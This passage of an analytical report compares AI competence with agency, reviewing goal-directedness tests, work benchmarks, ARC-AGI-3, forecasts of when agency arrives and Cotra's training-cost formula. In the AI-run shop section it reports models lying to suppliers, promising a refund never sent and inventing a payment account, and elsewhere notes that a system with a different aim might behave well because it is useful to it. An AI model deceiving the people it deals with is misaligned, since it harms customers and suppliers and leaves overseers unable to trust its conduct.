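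The lead may be smaller than it looks. The science tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, where a language model has an obvious advantage over any one person, and the human scores on the agentic axis come from a few measurements. Only 6% of the combinations of model and test had a score. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups lower on the agentic axis than the other six did, so that AI would soon pass all of them.

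The model also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. That is reasonable for an exam but doubtful for a long project. When someone is organizing a lunch, for example, knowing food law doesn't make up for never calling the caterer. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, but it didn't converge on an answer.

### Having an ability and using it

All these comparisons concern how well different models score, but agency can also lag behind competence inside a single model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a goal it has received, and measure it as

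GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error, so a careful model would measure several times and average the results. Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 9 and 10 centimetres tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 centimetres on average. Everitt and colleagues first have the model estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, and calculate from its errors how tall its towers should be. If the predicted height is 18.5 centimetres and its actual towers average 17, the model gains 1 centimetre over random choice out of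 a predicted 2.5, so its goal-directedness is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues ruled out conversation length as the cause of the drop in performance, and a prompt urging the model to "really go for it" recovered only part of it.

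This result shows how a model can pass a test of every skill in a job and still do the job badly. Goal-directedness was also fairly stable. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on four tasks, and that order had little to do with their overall performance. If the finding holds more widely, an index built from short tests would miss part of what makes an agent good.

The experiment was limited to toy blocks and eight models from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. Developers may also have trained the models to answer briefly, in which case a model that stopped measuring was competently pursuing a different goal.

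Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard models work for the goal in the prompt. Neither their score nor an ordinary benchmark could detect volition. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour is becoming weaker evidence of a system's aims. A system with a different aim might still do what people ask because that is useful to it.

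### Single documents and whole projects

The Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval are benchmarks that compare AI's work with a professional's, and for most of 2026 they gave very different impressions of how close AI was to doing people's jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
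|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce office files such as reports and spreadsheets from complete instructions | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Solve a problem in banking, consulting or law among many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project, usually in several media | 29 hours | 4% |

GDPval covers 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's and judged it at least as good on 74% of tasks. One project in the Remote Labor Index, which took a freelancer 60 hours, is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

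Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. They give an AI agent the client's brief and the files the freelancer started with, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as readily as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

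The gap between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't neatly measure the difference between competence and agency. If long projects were hard because they were long, success should fall as the time a person would need rises, but *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) found no such decline. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they took only a few minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder for AI, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that the method doesn't work for this mixture of jobs.

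The reasons for failure are mixed as well. Of the failed projects analyzed in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6% were of poor quality, such as drawings that looked like a child's, 35.7% were incomplete, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for instance because a house changed shape between views. Some projects failed in several ways. An unfinished video suggests weak agency, but a childish drawing is a failure of competence in a field that knowledge tests leave out. The 4% therefore partly reflects how uneven "broad" competence still was.

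Scores on the index have since risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Models with similar scores on general indices can evidently score very differently on whole projects.

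Part of the rise came from the scaffold. In the original tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a critic. The critic is a separate AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety added it because the agents doing the work rated it too highly. Noticing one's own errors is part of agency as defined here, so some of the agency comes from the critic and from the software that makes the two agents take turns.

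Evaluating a project takes agency too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it agreed with people on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges found 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a redesigned bathroom from its own 3D model, but it used an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and current agents tend to skip that kind of step.

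Both benchmarks leave out much of what agency involves. They give the AI everything it needs at the start and exclude conversation with a client, so the brief never changes partway through. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, require the AI to find the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65% on average in October. When Hong tested newer models in November, the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index were among those that fell short of the standard for employees.

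Smaller divergences also appear between models from one company. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 points on a version of GDPval that ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. But Opus 5 was worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts. So a model can become better at office work without knowing more, though these two models are both very capable and differ only in degree.

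### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the unusual test that Epoch AI had in mind. It puts an AI agent into games it has never played and, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains, rates how efficiently the agent learns the rules. The agent isn't told the aim, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and act on that guess. This requires agency, and stored knowledge helps very little. It doesn't require volition, since the game's designer has already decided what winning is and the agent only has to find out.

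People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored close to zero. A revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the top score as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. These models already had expert knowledge of many fields and could finish software tasks that take a person hours, so neither ability had prepared them to work out an unfamiliar goal.

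By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, against 7.8% for the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports scores of 61 and 59 for the same two models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines several tests. Two models of nearly equal general ability differed by about a factor of four at learning new games, which is hard to explain if one ability governs everything. This doesn't prove the contingent view, because once the test was public, companies could have trained on similar games, and a company that did so would pull ahead on this test whether or not that view is correct.

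In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can see as it works. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, so the rise during 2026 was from 0.50% to 62.7%. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, which was the same in both tests.

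The Next Web's 2026 article on the result, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. Better software can't fully explain the result, because the scaffold AutoGPT gave GPT-4 in 2023 helped very little. More likely, GPT-6 Astra could already work out the games but, in the standard scaffold, lost or mishandled some of what it had learned from earlier moves. Better context management would then let it use an ability it already had. OpenAI may also have trained the model to work with these context-management features, in which case the standard scaffold removes something the model had learned to rely on.

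Either way, the 99.9% reflects the model and its software together, as does every other agentic score, including METR's. So a company that tests a highly competent model only in a plain scaffold may badly underestimate how good an agent its customers could build with it.

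## Arguments that agency will take much longer to build

In 2025 several forecasters still thought AI was decades away from doing everything a remote worker does, and they saw agency as one of the main obstacles. Models were very bad agents at the time. Some of these forecasters said what results would change their minds, so events up to late 2026 partly test their arguments.

### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

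Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI researchers of his day were working on the easy part of intelligence. He based this partly on the order in which evolution produced different abilities. The table gives some dates from his chronology and shows where each would fall if the whole period lasted one day.

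| Event | Years ago, according to Brooks | Time on a one-day scale |
|---|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion | midnight, at the start |
| Fish and other early vertebrates | 550 million | 8:14 pm |
| Mammals | 250 million | 10:17 pm |
| Primates | 120 million | 11:11 pm |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 62 seconds before midnight |
| Writing | under 5,000 | the last eighth of a second |

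Palaeontologists would now revise several of these dates, but not their order. Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had noticed the same pattern in machines, writing in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is the rule of thumb that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

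Brooks and Moravec were mainly concerned with seeing and moving. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, extend Moravec's paradox to agency. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu dated advanced language to perhaps 100,000 years ago and noted that chess is far more recent. Such skills have had little time to evolve and have been under little selection pressure, so machines can overtake people at them quickly. Planning, noticing that a plan has failed and trying something else would be much older.

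Erdil also judges which human skills evolution has optimised by how much people differ in them. In a podcast about their forecasts with Matthew Barnett, then another Epoch AI researcher, he observed that computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software to go from a middling club chess player to a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. He concluded that evolution never optimised chess, which left room for huge differences between individuals. By contrast, nearly everyone can adapt a plan when circumstances change, and Barnett gave assembling flat-pack furniture as a physical skill of the same kind. On this view, the abilities that look ordinary because almost all adults have them will be the hardest for machines to match. Employers don't notice this because they interview for skills that vary between people.

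Converting evolutionary time into engineering time is risky, though. How long evolution took to produce something depends on whether anything was selecting for it. Animals never evolved wheels, for example, though wheels aren't hard to make. For most of Brooks's chronology, being able to do algebra wouldn't have helped any creature leave more descendants, so the late arrival of reasoning is weak evidence of how hard it is to build. Erdil's version avoids part of this problem because it requires only that human agency is already very good, which sets a high standard for a machine, and not that this standard must take long to reach.

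A language model also doesn't have to repeat the search, because it starts with text by people who already had agency, including their plans, complaints and accounts of what went wrong. The paradox has some clear exceptions too. Recognising objects is a very old ability that nearly everyone shares, yet neural networks became good at it in the 2010s, well before they could do competition mathematics. Erdil himself calls the pattern a tendency with counterexamples.

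In the interview, Patel also objected that long-term planning may be one of the newest human abilities. A lion can stalk a gazelle, but no animal can carry out the kind of plan that remote work requires. If planning is recent, the paradox implies that AI will learn it quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them much better information to learn from. He thought that an AI with the competences of an animal might already be close to AGI. The paradox therefore supports either a long or a short timeline, depending on whether organising a conference is more like stalking a gazelle or playing chess, and we can't determine which from when these abilities evolved.

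### Counting the abilities still to come

Besiroglu and Erdil also argue from the rate at which AI has gained major capabilities. Besiroglu told Patel that over about ten years AI learned to play complex games, then to use sophisticated language, then to reason abstractly with code and mathematics, which is roughly one major capability every three years. Over the same period, the computing used to train the largest models rose by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about a thousandfold for each capability. He suggested that AI might still need coherence over very long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images, sound and video together with text.

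If those three arrive at the old rate in years, they will be complete nine years after the interview, in about 2034. Counting by growth in computing gives a much later date, because three more capabilities need nine more orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought the world could add only three or four before data centres, power plants and chip factories consumed a sizeable share of its output. Suppose the world adds those by 2030 and gains one new capability. If computing then grows tenfold every three years, the remaining five or six orders of magnitude take another 15 to 18 years, and the last capability arrives between 2045 and 2048. The growth rate after 2030 is this report's assumption, but the result is close to Erdil's answer. He told Patel that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does in around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years sooner.

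The 11-year difference between the two dates comes entirely from whether one thinks time or computing produces breakthroughs. The count of abilities is also uncertain. Counting coding and mathematics separately would give a faster historical rate, and Erdil suspects that more than three abilities are missing, because each success tends to reveal another previously unnoticed weakness. He recalls that people once treated questions about what happens when you move one object on top of another as a crucial test of common sense. Models became good at these questions without transforming the economy.

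Patel objected that reinforcement learning had turned a pretrained model into a reasoning model with a small fraction of the original compute, so agency might not take much more either. Besiroglu replied that this step looks easy only in hindsight. Someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of processors, trillions of words of training data and efficient ways to run the model. He expected agency to look simple too, once years of supporting work had made it possible.

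Progress since then has been faster than the compute-based estimate implied. At the historical pace of about one order of magnitude a year, training compute would have grown perhaps fortyfold between early 2025 and late 2026, far short of a thousandfold. Yet METR's time horizons rose from about an hour to about a working week over that period. Besiroglu could fairly say that agency has not fully arrived, since his standard was completing long tasks across very different settings, "not just in specific software environments". His example was an AI downloading a newly released game it had never read about and playing it to the end. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, and scores on it rose steeply during 2026, but its puzzles are much smaller than a commercial game.

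### Erdil's forecast from revenue and computing

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. His median was 40 years in late 2023 and 30 in a podcast with Barnett recorded at about the same time as the article. Barnett asked him there whether someone who keeps revising in one direction ought to "update all the way", and Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to conclude that he was biased.

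Erdil extrapolates Nvidia's revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train and run AI models, and it publishes its accounts every quarter. He estimates what its revenue would be if AI did all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives a world total of around $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

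Erdil expects the growth rate of Nvidia's revenue to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cites internet companies, which doubled their combined revenue every year in the 1990s but have doubled it at most twice since, after inflation. He rejects two simpler projections of when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

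Nvidia's revenue has since risen well above the straight line. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier. Annualised revenue rose from $187 billion to $385 billion over that year, while the line would have reached only about $267 billion. The increase averaged nearly $50 billion per quarter, about two and a half times Erdil's rate.

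Growth at 106% a year would bring Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion in about five and a half years, in early 2032. With Erdil's slowdown, if the next doubling took one year, the following ones would take about 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2 and 5.9 years, and revenue would pass $20 trillion in about 2042. The date depends far more on the assumed slowdown than on Nvidia's reported results, and one year of fast growth can't rule out a later slowdown. The internet, Erdil's own example, grew very fast for ten years before that growth stopped.

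The threshold also rests on the questionable assumption that a chip maker's revenue will equal the wages of the workers AI replaces. If AI did the work for a tenth of the wage, remote work could be fully automated while Nvidia earned far less than $20 trillion. Revenue also combines what customers pay for agents with what they pay for answers, so it is a very indirect measure of agency.

Erdil checks his date with a calculation about computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one leading AI chip can do, so 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 a second, some ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's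 data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, one two-thousandth of the total for human brains.

AI systems still need more examples than people do to learn the same thing, so Erdil expects them at first to need at least as much computing as the workers they replace. He thinks existing revenue supports this. In early 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each top-end chip or its equivalent, about the same as world output per person, and revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT came out.

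Some of the calculation's assumptions make the date earlier and others make it later. It assumes spending of $10 trillion a year on data centres, about 28 times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2026. But it also assumes buying ten times more computing than Erdil's comparison needs, and that comparison includes every brain on Earth, although most people don't do remote work. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and an estimate ten or a hundred times lower would bring the date forward by many years.

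Erdil also claims that AI's speed advantage shrinks as tasks demand more agency. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people. They translate about a thousand times faster, but in early 2025 they were less than ten times faster at research tasks such as those done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. If he is right, forecasters who imagine millions of AI workers thinking a thousand times faster than people will overestimate how quickly agents will change the economy.

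Results from MirrorCode suggest a somewhat larger advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the biology toolkit gotree 6 to 49 times faster than an engineer working 40 hours a week would have. The advantage is probably smaller on work that is harder to check. Even 49 times is far less than a thousand, so Erdil's general point holds up.

Erdil also doubts that AI will take over AI research before other work and then improve itself very quickly, as many forecasters with short timelines expect. He thinks that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that progress also needs computing for experiments and data from the real world. He still gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least several months without much growth in computing. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models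 on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, which is a speedup but well short of tenfold.

### Ideas that may still be missing

If agency depends on an idea nobody has had yet, trends are of little use for predicting when it will arrive. In 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin expected agentic AGI to take more than ten years because she thought such an idea was missing. An agent has to reason about what its actions will cause, and she doubted that the main lines of AI research would produce systems that could do this.

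Records of the world don't easily show what causes what. Suppose conferences with expensive caterers have higher attendance. Good food may attract people, or popular conferences may have more money, and a model that only reads the records can't tell which explanation is right. An organiser who changed caterers at random for a few years could find out. Constantin also thought that an agent must keep its goal when its concepts change. If the venue closes and the conference moves online, the goal "fill the main hall" no longer makes sense, and the organiser has to recognise what it was for.

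Constantin's argument fits pretraining well, because a model in pretraining never acts, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. When a model edits a file, runs a program and sees a new error, it has intervened and observed the effect, and developers can easily produce such experience in software and video games. Constantin also expected incremental work on neural networks to fall short, and any breakthrough to come from rare researchers with a long-term vision of true AGI. In the three years after she wrote, incremental work took models from minutes-long tasks to week-long ones. But METR's tasks hardly test whether a model keeps its goal when its concepts change, so that part of her argument is still open.

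Erdil has seen missing abilities in much shorter tasks. In his conversation with Barnett, he described puzzles by Colin Fraser, who explores the limitations of language models. In one, a directory contains 16 numbered files, one of which holds a password. If a file is empty, so are all those with lower numbers, and every command costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models that could solve very hard mathematics problems opened files at random until they found it. In another puzzle, a password worth $3 is in one of ten files and each look costs $1. Finding it takes five or six looks on average, so a sensible player declines. The models usually played and lost money.

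Task length can't explain these failures, because the puzzles are tiny. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain them either. In Erdil's other example, Claude spent two or three days stuck in a cave called Mount Moon in the video game *Pokémon Red*, even though it could have told a player how to get out. Barnett expected problems of this general type to go away within a few years, but Erdil thought they would take longer.

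Cole Wyeth, a researcher who studies theoretical models of agents, argued in a 2025 online discussion that language models improve more slowly in domains that require more agency. He cited a METR comparison of several kinds of task, in which AI had improved much more slowly at driving, which he considered the most agentic, than at the others. He also argued that an agent fails as soon as it reaches something it cannot do, so steady gains in most skills could produce slow gains in agency.

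Wyeth also objected to the idea that models fail as agents because they aren't motivated to succeed. He worried that people were using two excuses to support each other, saying that models do badly because they don't care about the task and behave well because they aren't yet capable enough to misbehave. Together, these excuses can explain away almost any result.

He said he would change his mind, and put more than 75% on short timelines, if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's measurements passed 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Whether that meets his condition depends on what counts as realistic, since in October OpenAI's agents still failed most of its researchers' four- to eight-hour tasks. His broader rule has held up less well, because ARC-AGI-3 demands more agency than most tests, yet scores on it rose faster than on almost any other.

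### Whether new ideas have to be original

The most thorough version of the missing-idea argument comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search with rich feedback, and that people have discovered few of them. He thinks the impressive behaviour of language models should convince us that such behaviour takes less general intelligence than we thought, and he calls this the missing update.

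He thinks the clearest gap between people and language models is in where they get their concepts. A child works out for itself what a chair is and then learns the word, whereas a language model copies the concept from people's writing. A model also can't easily learn the process of discovery from text, because mathematicians publish proofs and leave out their false starts. Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, he would spread the probability of AGI over many decades.

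Demski agrees that models in 2025 did badly on novel problems. When he asked them to prove new theorems, they typically produced plausible arguments that somewhere assumed the conclusion. But he thinks a series of changes in training have each raised the limit on what models can learn. With pretraining alone, models can at best match what people can write. Training on people's ratings, which ChatGPT introduced to the public in 2022, raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Since 2024, training on problems with checkable answers has let models learn from successes that no person produced. He expects companies to keep finding such changes without a theory of intelligence, because they can try again after a failed attempt, whereas a single unforeseen problem in AI safety might be fatal.

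Demski also argues that a model needn't be very creative to speed up AI research, because it can do the laborious parts and give researchers more time for ideas. Tsvi replies that most people never have an idea of the necessary kind, and a genius has a few, so ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many. Tsvi gave the work then under way at AI companies less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. Demski's figure was about 60%, and he expected the annual chance to drop sharply afterwards, because companies could not keep expanding their computing power at the same rate.

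Recent results in mathematics favour Demski. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. But Erdil had never seen a model invent the concept that makes a theorem worth proving, which is a different achievement from proving the theorem. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which also fits Benson-Tilsen's view that originality is what's missing.

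This dispute is about AGI and only partly about agency. Running a conference, for example, takes persistence, judgement and the ability to recover from mistakes, but rarely a new algorithm. If Benson-Tilsen is right, AI could have broad competence and considerable agency while still relying on people for its most original ideas.

### AI-run shops

Running a small shop is a good test of agency because no single step is difficult. The owner has to find suppliers, set prices, restock and avoid giving goods away. Wyeth's leading example of AI incompetence was an AI-run vending machine business, and he said a high-school student would clearly do better.

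In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who argued for them, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

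Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better tools for tracking orders and customers, and additional branches in New York and London, the business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the change to procedures, such as making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff could still talk the model into foolish deals. Wyeth counts resistance to being fooled as part of agency, because an agent that accepts any convincing argument can also be misled by its own arguments.

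Andon Labs runs a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), that makes models easier to compare. Each model begins with $500 and manages a vending machine by writing to suppliers and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it, but its results varied widely. In one run it misunderstood a delivery, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up, which suggests that a bigger memory would not have prevented them.

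A later version simulates a full year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The model also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. By early 2026 models could keep a simple business going for a simulated year, which Wyeth's example had suggested was far off, but they made only about an eighth of the estimated profit.

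### Barnett's reply

Barnett agrees with most of Erdil's list of weaknesses but draws a different conclusion. AI mastered games in the late 2010s and natural language in the early 2020s, and it was mastering mathematics and reasoning when the two talked in 2025. Each area had looked very hard until shortly before AI mastered it. Barnett argues that if only three or four such areas remain, including agency, AI could have all the necessary abilities in 10 to 15 years, and it could master agency as suddenly as it mastered the others. He also expects the economic effects to come late but quickly, because most jobs need several of these abilities at once.

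Erdil gave three answers. First, the earlier successes took about nine orders of magnitude of growth in computing, and he expected only a little more than three more by 2030. Second, he agreed that AI would probably master another area by then, but guessed that it would be something other than agency, such as handling very long documents. Third, people have thought before that only one or two obstacles remained. Barnett recalled that researchers used to call certain problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would solve all the rest, and that the term has gone out of favour because solving some of them did not solve the others.

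Erdil was probably wrong about which area would see rapid progress next. By late 2026, AI agency in software had improved about as dramatically as AI mathematics had before it. But agency had not improved this much in every kind of work. The best model still failed on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the gains were fastest where software could check the result. This pattern fits both Barnett's claim that a skill can improve very quickly once companies train for it and Erdil's claim that agency consists of many skills.

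Barnett and Erdil disagree most about how far training on one kind of task helps with others. Barnett was surprised by how well language models converse about subjects that can't have appeared in that form in their training data, so he expects a moderate amount of training on real work to be enough. Erdil noticed that models trained to combine known results into proofs had not improved at proposing new concepts, and he takes this as a sign that training transfers narrowly.

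Erdil nevertheless thinks the remaining obstacle may be data. He put the probability above 80% that training on a trillion tokens of models making plans, carrying them out and correcting them would be enough to turn the models of 2025 into competent agents, but nobody had such a dataset. Barnett suggested recording people at work, training a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeded, and then using reinforcement learning to build on its successes. Erdil called this the most promising route he could see, but found it very hard to estimate what generating the data would cost.

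## What it costs to train a model on long tasks

Erdil found it very hard to say what the training data for a competent agent would cost. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had tackled a similar question in 2020, and hers is still the most explicit estimate of the extra effort that agency requires. It starts from the idea that if it takes a month to find out whether an attempt succeeded, the model needs a month of experience for every lesson.

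### Cotra's formula

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), by which she meant AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She multiplied three quantities:

training computation = F × H × N

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of reading or thinking that takes a person one second. Her central estimate was 10^16.
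- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training example.
- N is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. One word may be enough for a model that predicts text, but a model that organises conferences might need a month of data, because a bad choice of venue in the first week may do no harm until the guests arrive.

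A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 follow-up, says Cotra's median estimate for N, the number of training examples, is 22 trillion. If each example lasts one second and each second takes 10^16 operations, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 2.2 × 10^13 = 2.2 × 10^29 operations. If each example lasts a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and nothing else changes, training takes 2.2 × 10^35 operations, a million times as many.

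Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed at about the same rate. Together these would halve the cost of training about every 15 months. A factor of a million is 20 halvings, so on these assumptions, with flat spending, the need for longer examples could delay agency until about 25 years after competence.

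She didn't claim to know H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the possibilities into three ranges.

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 operations |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 11.6 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 operations |
| Long | 11.6 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 operations |

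Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake, since she wanted the ranges to be equally wide on a logarithmic scale.

### Why the examples might have to be long

Cotra thought that training on short examples could teach a model plenty of useful work, such as handling customer calls or completing a programmer's code. She expected learning new skills to be the hard part. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job. A model that could stand in for any worker would have to pick up new skills on the job as fast as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learned so efficiently. She expected they would have to train the model to be a good learner, and each training example would then cover the whole process of learning something. She took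 evolution as a guide to the length of these examples, because a slightly better learner leaves more descendants only after a generation, which usually lasted months or years.

She also applied the formula to a smaller goal, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With examples an hour long and a model bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, she estimated that training would take 2 × 10^25 operations and cost about $200 million. That would be a lot to pay for a model that learns games, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained one.

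In 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognise objects. A one-hour AGI can diagnose patients and write short articles, and a one-month AGI can supervise a large project or found a company. He thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since people can nearly always split longer projects into parts. He considered the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

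Ngo expected long tasks to come last partly because staying coherent over time is hard even for people, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. Also, the longer a model works, the less its situation resembles its training. He cited Cotra's point about computing, and added that long tasks take more calendar time, so developers can't collect as much data. Her formula leaves out calendar time. Buying more chips wouldn't shorten a task like organising a real conference, which takes a month.

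On Ngo's scale, a broadly competent system with little agency is a t-AGI with a small t. METR's time horizons look similar but are easier to meet, because they require only 50% success and cover mostly software, so a model with a 16-hour horizon isn't a 16-hour AGI. Ngo forecast that at the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. This was probably right, since GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was under four hours even on software.

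### How much a reward can teach

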